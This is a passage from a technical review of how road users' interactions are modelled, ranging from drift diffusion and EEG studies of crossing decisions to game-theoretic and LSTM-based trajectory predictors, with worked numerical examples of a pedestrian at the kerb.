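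Response times followed a different pattern. Drivers who went first took longer to press the accelerator when the time gap was larger, but distance had no detectable effect. A standard drift diffusion model gets this backwards. A longer gap is stronger evidence for going, so the total should reach the threshold sooner. Zgonnikov and colleagues resolved this by letting the thresholds close in as the car approaches:

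$$dx=\alpha\big(\mathrm{TTA}+\beta d-\theta\big)dt+dW,\qquad b(t)=\pm\frac{b_0}{1+e^{-k(\mathrm{TTA}-\tau)}}$$

The drift depends on TTA and distance $d$, and $\theta$ is the combined value at which the evidence is neutral. The thresholds $b(t)$ depend only on TTA. A driver with 6 s has time to collect more evidence than a driver with 4 s, who must decide before the opportunity passes. Two simpler models, one with constant drift and one with varying drift but fixed thresholds, predicted the choices just as well but did not predict the rise in response times, so recording only who went first would not have been enough to distinguish the three models.

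The full model has eight free parameters, so it could have matched the data just because it is flexible. To check, the researchers fitted it to eight of the nine combinations of TTA and distance and predicted the ninth, repeating this for each combination. The predictions still matched the choices and response times, though less closely. They were least accurate for a car 150 m away with a TTA of 4 s, which means a speed of 135 km/h, unlikely on a city street.

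Zgonnikov and colleagues could not tell when a driver had decided to wait, because nothing in the car's motion marks that moment. Theisen and colleagues had participants press a key for either decision, so they could time both, and their results count against thresholds that close in symmetrically. They fitted a separate model to each of 21 combinations of speed and TTA. As expected, drift rose with TTA, but the thresholds were closest together at a TTA of about 5 s and wider apart for both shorter and longer gaps. The evidence also started out biased towards crossing when the car was fast, and therefore far away.

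Theisen and colleagues suggest that pedestrians see distance at a glance and initially lean towards crossing or waiting based on it, then decide based on TTA, which takes longer to judge. Their approach uses 105 parameters, compared with eight for the model with closing thresholds. The better fit justifies the extra parameters under AIC, but narrowly fails to under BIC, which penalizes complexity more. The results are therefore consistent with the general mechanism but leave open exactly how the thresholds behave. Response times in their study were longest at TTAs of 5 to 6 s and shorter on either side, which may be why a study that covered only 4 to 6 s found a steady rise.

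Gustav Markkula of the University of Leeds co-authored all three studies, so they are not independent of each other. A newer Delft thesis, *Knowing When to Move* (van Waveren, 2026), extends the approach to drivers who meet at a passage too narrow for two cars. Its models captured both choices and response times and carried over between 36 people in a laboratory and 175 online, but Zgonnikov supervised the thesis.

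### Do brain signals support the theory?

Very different mechanisms can produce the same choices and response times, so some researchers have looked for evidence accumulation in the brain. The centro-parietal positivity (CPP) is a voltage recorded over the top and back of the head with electroencephalography (EEG). In laboratory tasks, it builds up while a person is deciding and peaks at the response. *Improving models of pedestrian crossing behavior using neural signatures of decision-making* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same happens when people decide to cross a road. Sixteen people watched a car approach on a screen from 40 m away, with a TTA of 2.5 to 4 s, and pressed a key to cross.

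The signal began to rise about 0.35 s after the car appeared and peaked at the key press, as in simpler tasks. The researchers used this signal to choose between two accounts of what people accumulate. In the perception-based account, people accumulate the difference between the TTA and a critical value. In the utility-based account, they accumulate the expected benefit of crossing now, which is the progress gained minus a discomfort that grows as the car gets closer. Both models used closing thresholds and fitted the behaviour almost equally well, but the utility-based model fitted slightly better.

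The brain signal distinguished the two models more clearly. Over the last 0.4 s before the response, it correlated with the accumulated evidence in both models, but more strongly in the utility-based model at every TTA. When the gap was short and people waited, the perception-based model predicted that the evidence would first favour crossing and then reverse, but the recordings contained no sign of this.

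Two curves that both rise towards the same moment will correlate almost regardless of what causes them, so the difference between the models is better evidence than the correlation. The signal also peaked when people waited for the car to pass and then pressed the key, which Ma and colleagues describe as arguably more a timing task than a weighing of evidence. The study supports the idea that something accumulates before a crossing decision, but it is weaker evidence about what accumulates.

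*Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing*, by Ma, Yan and colleagues, reports a follow-up with 25 participants. In half the blocks, participants also counted how often a particular letter occurred in a recording. This distraction made them slower, and the virtual car hit more of them. They crossed more often than usual at short gaps and less often at long ones, as if the car's approach mattered less to them.

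The best model reproduced this by having distraction weaken the response to the evidence. It did better than models in which distraction made people more cautious or their decisions noisier. The CPP was also weaker under distraction. But at the shortest gap, 2.5 s, every version of the model predicted that undistracted people would cross more often and more slowly than they did.

### The Commotions model

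All of these models treat the approaching car as an object whose movement supplies evidence. They give the driver no goals and no reactions to the pedestrian. *Explaining human interactions on the road* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which both road users perceive, evaluate, predict and decide. It is known as the Commotions model, after the Leeds research project behind it. Its parts come from separate branches of psychology, and researchers can switch off most of them individually.

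The simulated pedestrian knows their own position and speed exactly but sees the car's position with random error. A Kalman filter turns these readings into a range of plausible positions and speeds for the car. At each instant, the pedestrian acts on a random draw from this range rather than on the filter's best estimate, which an engineer would normally use. A car that is 3.6 s away might therefore seem 3.2 s away at one moment and 4.1 s at the next.

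The pedestrian then works out how good each available action $a$, such as setting off or staying put, would be if the driver did $b$, which is either to go first or to give way. This is the sum of the rewards that the pedestrian can expect from then on:

$$u(a,b)=\max_{\Omega}\left[\int_t^\infty K(t')\,\delta(t'-t)\,dt'-R(\Omega)\right],\qquad K=k_g v-k_{dv}v^2-k_{da}\dot v^2$$

$K$ is the reward at each moment. It increases as the pedestrian makes progress at speed $v$ and decreases with the effort of moving fast or changing speed. The function $\delta$ makes later rewards count for less, $\Omega$ is the order of passing (first or second), and $R$ is a penalty for breaking the priority rules. The formula needs no penalty for collisions because it considers only futures in which one party passes before the other. The tanh function maps the result to a value $V_{a|b}$ between −1 and 1.

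The pedestrian does not know what the driver will do, and so weights each possibility by its probability:

$$V_a=\sum_b P_{b|a}V_{a|b},\qquad P_{b|a}=\frac{e^{A_{b|a}}}{\sum_{b'}e^{A_{b'|a}}}$$

The model represents theory of mind through $A_{b|a}$, which measures how strongly the pedestrian expects the driver to choose behaviour $b$. The model calculates it mainly by repeating the value calculation from the driver's side, assuming that drivers tend to do what suits them. It can also include evidence from how the car is moving. Because the probability of $b$ depends on the pedestrian's own action $a$, the pedestrian can take into account that stepping forward may make the driver give way. Game theorists usually write this mutual dependence as a table of payoffs.

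Suppose, using invented numbers, that setting off is worth 0.6 to the pedestrian if the driver gives way and −0.8 if not, while staying put is worth 0.1 either way. If the driver is equally likely to give way or not, setting off is worth 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1, which is less than 0.1, so the pedestrian should stay put. Setting off is better once the probability that the driver gives way exceeds about 0.64.

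These values fluctuate with every new glimpse of the car, so the pedestrian smooths them over time:

$$\hat V_a(k)=\left(1-\frac{\Delta t}{T}\right)\hat V_a(k-1)+\frac{\Delta t}{T}V_a(k)$$

This is also evidence accumulation, with the value of an action as the evidence. $\Delta t$ is the length of a simulation step $k$, and $T$ sets how long earlier values count. The pedestrian changes behavior only when the smoothed value of some action exceeds that of changing nothing by a set margin.

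Control is also intermittent. A pedestrian makes occasional changes of speed, and a driver makes occasional changes of acceleration. Each change follows a fixed smooth course once it has begun, and overlapping changes add up:

$$C(k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}g_{a^*(k-i)}\,G(i)$$

Here $C$ is the resulting speed or acceleration, $G$ is the standard time course of an adjustment, and $g$ is the size of the action $a^*$ chosen $i$ steps earlier. Unlike an IDM driver, a driver in this model cannot make continuous small corrections.

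### Which parts are necessary?

Most modellers start with a recording and adjust a model until it fits. Markkula and colleagues started with five behaviours that observers had already described in real traffic, and asked which parts of the model were needed to produce them:

- Short-stopping: a driver who is giving way brakes harder than necessary and stops well before the crossing point.
- Priority assertion: a driver who does not intend to give way speeds up.
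- Yield acceptance hesitation: a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is yielding.
- Gap acceptance hesitation: a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding.
- Early yield acceptance: a pedestrian starts to cross before a yielding car has stopped.

They first tested 36 versions without any noise, each across a grid of up to 100,000 parameter settings. A version failed on a behaviour if no plausible setting produced it. This is stricter than finding one good fit, because badly chosen parameters can't explain a failure.

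| Version of the model | What it still could not produce |
|---|---|
| Values actions by looking only 0.5 s ahead | Short-stopping, priority assertion, gap acceptance hesitation |
| The same, plus theory of mind | Short-stopping, priority assertion |
| Values the whole future, plus theory of mind that includes the effect of one's own actions | Gap acceptance hesitation |
| The same, plus noisy perception, Bayesian filtering and evidence accumulation | None of the five |

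The simplest version failed to reproduce short-stopping because, over half a second, braking harder than necessary has only disadvantages. In the encounter, a driver who has to brake at 1.9 m/s² gains nothing in that time by braking at 2.5 m/s². A driver who looks further ahead can see that braking harder will make the pedestrian feel safer and set off sooner, which lets the car move on sooner. This also requires the driver to realize that the pedestrian's choice depends on the braking, so the model needed both a longer look-ahead and theory of mind.

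Simulated pedestrians hesitated in front of a car that was not yielding only when noise was added to their perception. Noise added to the values themselves made them speed up and slow down at random. Perceptual noise causes hesitation because a pedestrian might misjudge the 3.6 s TTA by, for example, one second in either direction. If the car seems 4.6 s away, crossing is only a little more attractive than at 3.6 s, but if it seems 2.6 s away, the pedestrian, who needs 2.5 s, would only just escape. Underestimating the TTA therefore lowers the value of crossing more than overestimating it raises it, so uncertainty makes crossing look worse on average. The same mechanism makes simulated pedestrians who do cross walk faster than they need to, as real ones do, though the researchers had not aimed for this.

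### Two experiments

Markkula and colleagues then compared the model with people. In the first experiment, 60 participants stood in the room-sized simulator that Pekkanen and colleagues had used, and most of the data came from the same sessions. Two cars approached at 25 to 35 mph, 2 to 5 s apart, and participants could cross between them. In half of the trials the second car yielded. The 7,200 trials showed the two waves of crossing, one early and one as the yielding car came almost to a stop.

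The researchers drew 500 parameter settings at random from those that had passed the earlier tests, so that the simulated population varied as people do. They did not fit the parameters to these data. Only versions of the model with both Bayesian filtering and evidence accumulation produced the two waves. The researchers used this result to choose their final version, so its predictions were not fully independent of the data.

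The second experiment, a cleaner test, linked the pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator, and 32 pairs of people met in the same virtual street 1,280 times in all. The pedestrian came to the kerb from behind an obstruction when the car was 3 to 7 s away, with or without a zebra crossing. The researchers asked both participants to imagine that they were late for a meeting, so that neither would just wait for the other. In the simulations, the model controlled both parties and predicted well how often the pedestrian went first and how this depended on the gap and the zebra crossing.

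This is a strong result for a model whose parameters the researchers never fitted to these people. However, it only covers who went first, and a model can predict that correctly while getting the approach, the braking and the moment of stepping out wrong. In simulations where the car and the pedestrian would arrive at the same time and the pedestrian had no clear priority, the car almost always went first, as also observed in real traffic.

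### What its authors concede

The results do not prove that people think this way. Markkula and colleagues accept that other mechanisms might explain the data as well or better. People may have learned what to do in each situation without predicting what anyone will do, or they may follow simple visual rules. Markkula and colleagues argue that any alternative would still have to account for all five behaviours, so it would probably be just as complicated. They call for tests that compare rival frameworks.

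Some parameter settings also produced pedestrians or drivers who stopped and never started again, even when the way was clear. The researchers excluded those settings before comparing the model with people. They trace the problem largely to their formula for accumulation, and suggest trying more general ones. This is a problem for virtual testing, because a pedestrian who freezes at the kerb can hold up the simulated traffic indefinitely. The model's drivers also asserted priority much less strongly than real drivers, who may speed up partly to shorten the pedestrian's wait.

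The model's most serious limitation is that it covers only one car and one pedestrian, on paths that cross at a single point, with both changing only their speed. It does not include groups of pedestrians or a second car that hides the first. The paper describes extending the model to more situations and checking the result as "no small task". It argues that mechanistic modelling is approaching its limits here, and that models learned from data are a natural alternative for the realistic, general-purpose road users that virtual testing needs. The paper adds that a learned model would still have to reproduce behaviours like short-stopping, and that training it to match recorded trajectories does not guarantee this.

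## How do game-theoretic models treat two people who react to each other?

The pedestrian's best choice depends on what the driver will do, and the driver's best choice depends on the pedestrian. Game theory is the mathematical study of such mutually dependent choices. It starts with payoffs, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each person. For the encounter at the kerb, suppose that the payoffs are as follows, with the driver's first:

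| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | −100, −100 | 0, −2 |
| Driver waits | −2, 0 | −3, −3 |

In this invented example, giving way delays a road user by 2 seconds, and a collision is as bad as a 100-second delay. If both wait, each loses 3 seconds because they still have to settle who goes first. This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

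### Three equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither person could do better by changing only their own strategy. If the driver goes, the pedestrian loses 100 by going and 2 by waiting, so the pedestrian waits. If the pedestrian waits, the driver loses nothing by going and 3 by waiting, so the driver goes. "Driver goes, pedestrian waits" is therefore an equilibrium, and so is "pedestrian goes, driver waits".

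In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. Let $q$ be the probability that the pedestrian goes. The driver is willing to randomize only if going and waiting are equally good on average:

$$-100q=-2q-3(1-q)\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{3}{101}\approx 0.03$$

The table is symmetric, so the driver also goes with probability 3/101. Both then wait in (98/101)², or about 94%, of encounters, and both go in about one in 1,100. Each loses 2.97 on average, more than they would lose by always giving way to someone who goes. If they replayed the game whenever both waited, it would take an average of 17 rounds for someone to move.

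The definition of an equilibrium does not determine which of the three will occur. Real people use priority rules, small differences in arrival time and each other's movements to decide. A modeller has to add some way of selecting one equilibrium, and the main proposals differ in what they add.

### Letting one side move first

The simplest addition is an order of moves. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) has the pedestrian decide first and the driver respond, and solves the game backwards from the driver's choice. With the payoffs above, a driver who sees the pedestrian step out gets −100 for continuing and −2 for braking, so the driver brakes. The pedestrian foresees this and crosses. The paper suggests using the car's arrival time minus the pedestrian's crossing time as the payoff. In the running example this is 1.1 s, which also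 favours crossing.

The order of moves decides the outcome here, because the driver would win by committing first. If pedestrians learn that an autonomous vehicle always brakes, they can always go first, and the vehicle may hardly move in a busy street. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, make the car the leader instead. Their car works out how a human driver would respond to each of its possible plans, then picks the plan with the best result for itself:

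$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H),\qquad u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the current situation, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the actions of the car and the human, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their payoffs. $R_H$ came from inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for payoffs that would make people's recorded movements look like good choices. The resulting car merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to push them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first, although none of these manoeuvres had been programmed as signals.

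Leader-follower planning, also called a Stackelberg game, is risky if the human does not respond. Suppose some pedestrians have not noticed the car and will step out regardless. If the car's penalty is 100 for going when a pedestrian is inattentive, 0 for going otherwise, and 2 for waiting, then going is better only if fewer than 2% of pedestrians are inattentive. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) reduce this uncertainty by letting the car, for example, inch forward at an intersection and use the other driver's reaction to estimate their style or attention.

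### Sequential Chicken

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, test a model in which neither side leads. In Sequential Chicken, a pedestrian and a car approach a collision point over a grid of squares. On each turn both choose at the same moment to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). The value of being $y$ and $x$ squares away at turn $t$ is the equilibrium value of a table whose entries are the values of the next positions:

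$$V_t(y,x)=\operatorname{value}\Big[\,V_{t+1}(y-a,\;x-b)\,\Big]_{a,b\,\in\{1,2\}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of squares that the car and the pedestrian advance, so the table has four entries. A computer solves the game backwards from the end of the encounter. The value of the game that follows replaces the fixed payoff of −3 for "both wait". As the players approach each other, each becomes more likely to slow down. Once one slows down and the other does not, the other passes first. The car always keeps some chance of not yielding, however small, so pedestrians cannot count on it to stop.

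Soni and Fox ran the model on a small real vehicle with one passenger and a top speed of 0.2 m/s. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times, taking small steps to slow themselves to about the vehicle's speed. The pedestrian and vehicle were on course to meet at 572 moments in the recordings, and the pedestrian passed first in 57% of them. Pedestrians yielded more as they got closer, as the model predicts. But the model fitted the data best when a crash counted as only 3 s of delay, whereas the vehicle's own software used 100 s.

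The fitted collision cost of three seconds is too low to reflect how people value a real collision. The vehicle was slow, and a safety passenger could stop it at any time. The passenger had to do so three times, and the participants said afterwards that they had been testing the safety system on purpose. The fitted cost may also mix collisions with the milder discomfort of a near miss, because the model assigns the same penalty to both.

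At distances under 1 m, almost every pedestrian yielded, while the model predicts that about half would. This is because the model doesn't let either player stop, as a real pedestrian would. If both players slow down when they are three squares away, they reach two squares, where every move ends in a collision. Slowing together is then as bad as going together, so each player slows about half the time.

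### Limited reasoning and noisy choices

Other fixes relax the assumption that people calculate perfectly. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 person follows a fixed habit, a level-1 person responds as well as possible to level-0 behaviour, and so on upwards. If level-0 people keep going, a level-1 pedestrian waits, and a level-2 driver expects this and goes. That encounter runs smoothly, but two level-1 people both wait and two level-2 people collide. The model therefore replaces the choice of an equilibrium with assumptions about how many people reason at each level. *Pride and Prejudice*, a study of lane changes (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), states that experimenters rarely encounter anyone at level 3.

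Quantal response keeps the payoffs but makes choices noisy. People choose better actions more often, though not always:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

$U(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise in the choice. If the driver thinks there is a 1% chance that the pedestrian will go, the expected payoff is −1 for going and −2.99 for waiting. With $\beta=1$, the driver then goes 88% of the time. If the driver puts that chance at 5%, this falls to 11%. A driver who always chose the action with the higher expected payoff would switch from always going to always waiting at about 3%.

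This describes graded behaviour better but does not resolve the standoff. If both people choose this way and expect the same of each other, each goes with probability 5.7% in the symmetric equilibrium. With ten times the noise, this probability rises to 18%, but both then go at the same time in about 3% of encounters.

### Caring about the other person

Drivers often let others in at some cost to themselves, which purely selfish payoffs do not explain well. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, add a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle $\varphi$ that sets how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff:

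$$g_1=\cos(\varphi_1)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi_1)\,r_2$$

$r_1$ is the person's own payoff and $r_2$ is the other person's. An angle of 0° is egoistic, 45° is prosocial and 90° is altruistic. At −45°, the person is competitive and tries to get a higher payoff than the other.

If the driver decides first, going lowers the pedestrian's payoff by 2 and waiting lowers the driver's by 2, so the driver gives way when their orientation angle exceeds 45°. If rain raises the pedestrian's loss from waiting to 4, an angle of 27° is enough. If both choose at once, the orientation may not help, because two prosocial people find either order equally good and still have to settle on one.

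Schwarting and colleagues tested the idea on 92 merges from NGSIM, a set of American motorway recordings. They learned the payoffs from driving data, computed a Nash equilibrium for several candidate angles, and chose the angle whose predicted movement best matched what the driver had done so far. A game between egoists had a mean squared position error 5% lower than a baseline model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Using the best fixed angle for each merge cut the baseline error by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge cut it by 25%.

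So most of the gain came from the angle and relatively little from the game. In one merge, the driver in the target lane looked egoistic at first, prosocial while dropping back to make room, and egoistic again when closing the gap. An angle that changes within a few seconds is hard to interpret as a personality trait. It may only reflect whether the driver is making room at that moment, which is useful for prediction but explains less than the psychological name suggests.

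The model uses a simultaneous game because in much of traffic it is unclear who leads. Its angles must also be estimated, and observed movement provides little information about them when the cars barely affect each other.

### Misjudging probabilities

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes regular ways in which people depart from expected payoffs. They feel losses more than equal gains, and they overweight small probabilities. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, apply it to drivers who enter a roundabout in front of a circulating car or wait for it to pass. A probability $p$ counts in the decision as

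$$w(p)=\frac{p^\gamma}{\big(p^\gamma+(1-p)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The fitted value of $\gamma$ was 0.67, so a probability of 1% counts as about 4% and one of 90% as about 76%. At the kerb, the break-even point is 3%, so a driver who thinks the pedestrian will cross with probability 1% should go, but a driver who weights that 1% as 4% waits.

Sun and colleagues also learned the payoffs by inverse reinforcement learning, using 67 pairs of cars. Their model predicted the decision correctly in 95% of cases, against 82% for a rule that compares the two cars' arrival times. A small neural network reached 97% when the researchers shuffled one-second pieces of the recordings between training and test data, so that the same encounter could appear in both. Its accuracy was only 65% when they kept whole encounters apart.

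The result supports the model's structure more than prospect theory. The model counts every outcome as a gain, so it contains no loss aversion, and the fitted value function is almost a straight line. The only part of prospect theory left is the distortion of probabilities. Sun and colleagues did not report how the model performs without this distortion, so its contribution is unclear.

### Neither fully rational nor silent

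Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, object to three common assumptions of game-theoretic traffic models: that players maximize payoffs rationally, that they do not communicate, and that they choose from a short list of actions such as "yield" or "merge". Experiments contradict the assumption of rationality, and field studies show that drivers signal their plans through movement, lights and horns. A short list of actions leaves out how hard someone brakes, which an autonomous vehicle needs to know.

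The objection applies to some of these models more than others. Quantal response models don't assume perfect rationality, and Sadigh and colleagues' car plans continuous movements that people can read as signals. But both still explain behaviour in terms of maximizing a payoff. Siebinga and colleagues instead assume that drivers keep a plan until it feels too risky, then look for one that is good enough.

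Their communication-enabled interaction model gives each driver four components:

- A plan: the constant acceleration $a$ that minimizes $\sum_t (v_t-v_d)^2+a_t^2$ over the next 6 s, where $v_d$ is the desired speed. The driver initially plans without regard to the other car.
- Communication: the car's position, speed and acceleration, which the other driver observes, with some error in speed.
- A belief: a range of positions where the other car may be at each future moment. It is wider if that car has recently accelerated and braked inconsistently.
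- Perceived risk: the probability, according to the plan and the belief, that the two cars will overlap.

A driver whose perceived risk exceeds a personal upper threshold makes a new plan that lowers the risk. The driver returns to normal speed once the risk has stayed below a lower threshold for 1.6 s. A standoff can therefore end without an equilibrium, because the driver with the lower tolerance acts first and the other then has less reason to act. The thresholds also shift with the drivers' relative position and speed, which gives one driver more reason to act than the other.

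Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, compared the model with the behavior of nine pairs of people in a simulator. Each person saw both roads from above on their own screen and controlled only their own speed. The two drivers came out of a tunnel 50 m before the merge point at about 10 m/s, on course to collide. Neither driver had the right of way, and a collision froze the simulation for 20 s. Each pair drove 11 combinations of head start and speed difference ten times, for a total of 990 trials.

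| | Human pairs | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 990 trials | 28 | 29 |
| Mean gap at the merge point | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |

The model also reproduced how unequally drivers adjusted to each other. In one pair, the left driver, whose upper threshold was 0.49, did most of the adjusting, while the right driver, whose upper threshold was 0.63, barely changed speed. As in the experiment, a driver with a larger head start was more likely to merge first. A faster driver was less likely to merge first, though the model understated this effect.

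The researchers fitted each driver's thresholds to that driver's speed one second after leaving the tunnel. This fit did not directly target the later gaps and collisions, which makes the match more impressive. But they set ten other parameters by hand, tuned some of them to the human data, and did not test the model on new drivers. Simulated drivers sometimes misread each other and came to a complete stop, which no participant did. The setting also had no steering or right of way.

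Communication in this model is fairly limited. Drivers express a plan by carrying it out, and the observer estimates only where the car will be, not what its driver wants. The model therefore cannot represent a driver who brakes early to invite a pedestrian to cross, a behavior that the Commotions model could reproduce only with theory of mind. The general framework allows such signals, but this version does not include them.

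### Inferring payoffs from traffic

Li and colleagues put communication back into a game. Their driver wants to change lanes and reasons at level 2 about a level-1 driver in the target lane. Besides speed, comfort and safety, the driver's payoff has a term for revealing how determined they are ("pride") and one for finding out whether the other will give way ("inquiry"). Each possible trajectory $\zeta$ has a probability that rises with its payoff:

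$$P(\zeta)\propto e^{R(\zeta)},\qquad R(\zeta)=\theta\cdot f(\zeta)$$

The features $f$ are measurable properties of the trajectory, such as acceleration and headway. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

In one NGSIM recording, a driver slowed before changing lanes. The model without communication predicted that the driver would accelerate and stay in lane, which scored slightly better on speed and comfort. The model with communication predicted the slowing, because slowing would draw a more informative reaction from the other driver. Including communication cut the average final displacement error on test scenes from 1.715 to 1.463 m over 24 lane changes that drivers had to make, but only from 1.146 to 1.068 m over 16 optional ones.

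The samples are small, and the test scenes came from the same encounters as the training scenes. On the test scenes from the necessary lane changes, removing pride increased the error slightly more than removing inquiry (to 1.589 m, against 1.574 m), although Li and colleagues conclude that inquiry matters more. The fitted weight on pride was negative on average, so most drivers seemed to avoid making their intentions obvious. In a check with ten people in linked driving simulators, the "pride" and "prejudice" values had only marginally significant correlations with how clearly participants felt they had communicated.

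Like neural predictors, payoffs learned in this way are fitted by adjusting numbers until recorded movement becomes probable, and both can pick up habits of one motorway that do not hold elsewhere. But the payoffs have fewer numbers to adjust. Li and colleagues' payoff for the driving itself has nine named weights, which apply to outcomes such as a short headway. When the road changes or the other car does something new, a modeller can recompute which action is best. A neural predictor links past movement directly to future movement, with no separate account of what the driver wants.

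That advantage depends on the modeller having listed the right features, because the method cannot add a missing one. The learned weights also reflect both what people want and how noisy their choices are. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as making choices ten times less noisy, so the data cannot separate the two, and Li and colleagues fix $\beta$ at 1. They also fix the weight on collisions at −10 instead of learning it. Ordinary traffic recordings contain almost no crashes from which to learn how much drivers want to avoid them, yet this weight sets the probability of going at 3 in 101 in the encounter at the kerb.

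## How do LSTM and Transformer predictors learn to forecast movement?

Neural predictors have to learn from recorded traffic what mechanistic models state as forces, thresholds or payoffs. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, a survey, state the task as estimating

$$P(Y\mid X,I)$$

where $X$ is the recent movement of everyone in the scene, $I$ is the context, such as the map and traffic lights, and $Y$ is everyone's movement over the next few seconds.

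To train a predictor, researchers cut recordings into pieces and feed it the start of each one. They then compute a loss, a number that measures how badly its forecast fits what happened next. A program adjusts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of pieces.

### A running memory

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a track one position at a time. After each position it updates its memory $c_t$, a list of numbers, and outputs another list, the hidden state $h_t$:

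$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much old memory to keep, how much new content $\tilde c_t$ to add and how much of the memory to output. The network computes the gates and the new content from the latest position and the previous hidden state. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

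Suppose one entry of the memory tracks how far the pedestrian at the kerb has shifted towards the road, and its value is 0.8. The pedestrian then shifts a little more. If the keep gate is 0.9, the add gate 0.5 and the new content 0.6, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.02. Entries in a real network may not have such clear meanings. But if pedestrians in the training data who shifted like this usually stepped out, training will link that state of the memory to a forecast of crossing. A constant-velocity model would instead forecast that the pedestrian keeps moving slowly across the road at the speed of that small shift.

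### Neighbours on a grid

A plain LSTM reads one person's track and ignores everyone else. Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Social LSTM*, gave each pedestrian in a crowd an LSTM, with the same weights for all, and connected them by social pooling. The method lays a grid around person $i$ and adds up the hidden states of the neighbours in each cell:

$$H^i_t(m,n)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\mathbf 1_{mn}\big[x^j_t-x^i_t,\;y^j_t-y^i_t\big]\,h^j_{t-1}$$

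Here $N_i$ is the set of neighbours, and $\mathbf 1_{mn}$ is 1 if neighbour $j$ is in cell $(m,n)$ and 0 otherwise. Person $i$'s LSTM takes the filled grid and that person's own position as input. Because a hidden state summarizes recent movement, the grid carries some information about where the neighbours are heading.

The network outputs a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution for the next position, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability this distribution assigns to the recorded position. In use, the model reads 3.2 s of movement and forecasts the next 4.8 s in steps of 0.4 s, using each predicted position as input for the next step. Alahi and colleagues chose some of the network's settings by testing it on crowds they simulated with the social force model.

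Pooling cut the average error on five sets of recordings from 0.44 to 0.27. A simpler version that pooled only the neighbours' positions reached 0.28, so the hidden states added little. The benefit of pooling is uncertain, though. Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trajectron++* that a later paper from the group behind Social LSTM found it slightly worse on average than the plain LSTM.

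The evidence from motorways is clearer. *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) uses a grid three lanes wide and 13 rows long, with each row about one car length long. The network forecasts 5 s of movement from 3 s of history. It takes in five positions per second, though *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that takes in 2.5. Small filters slide over the grid, so what the network learns about a car in one cell also helps with cars in neighbouring cells, even if few training examples had a car there. On the NGSIM motorway recordings, the root mean squared error after 5 s was 6.27 m for a plain LSTM, 4.55 m with the original pooling and 4.37 m with the sliding filters.

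A grid like this one only lets the network take into account what is within 27 m ahead or behind. In the encounter at the kerb, the car starts 50 m away and would enter such a grid after 1.6 s, by which time the pedestrian's 1.1 s window for setting off safely has closed.

### Why one forecast is not enough

Suppose that half of all pedestrians in this encounter set off at once at 1.4 m/s and half wait. After 2.5 s, the first group has crossed the 3.5 m lane and the second is still at the kerb. If a model must give a single forecast $y$, in metres from the kerb, its expected squared error is

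$$L(y)=\tfrac12\,y^2+\tfrac12\,(3.5-y)^2$$

The expected squared error is smallest at $y=1.75$, the middle of the lane, where it is 3.1 m². Forecasting either of the pedestrians' two actual behaviours gives an error of 6.1 m². Training therefore teaches the network to predict a position that no pedestrian occupies. When the car arrives after 3.6 s, the pedestrians who cross have covered 5 m, but the forecast is at 2.5 m, still in the car's path. A car that planned around this forecast would brake even though every pedestrian is on one pavement or the other.

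Other losses don't solve the problem. With absolute instead of squared error, every point between the kerbs is an equally good forecast if half of pedestrians wait and half cross, and if 60% wait, the best single forecast is that everyone waits. A single Gaussian like Social LSTM's would peak at 1.75 m with a standard deviation of 1.75 m, so mid-lane would still be the most probable position.

A model therefore needs several forecasts, each with a probability. Deo and Trivedi defined six manoeuvres, combining three lateral ones (keep lane, change left, change right) with braking or normal driving. Their network outputs a probability for each manoeuvre and a Gaussian track for each. A recording contains only the manoeuvre that the driver chose, $m_{\text{true}}$, so the loss is

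$$-\log\big(P(Y\mid m_{\text{true}},X)\;P(m_{\text{true}}\mid X)\big)$$

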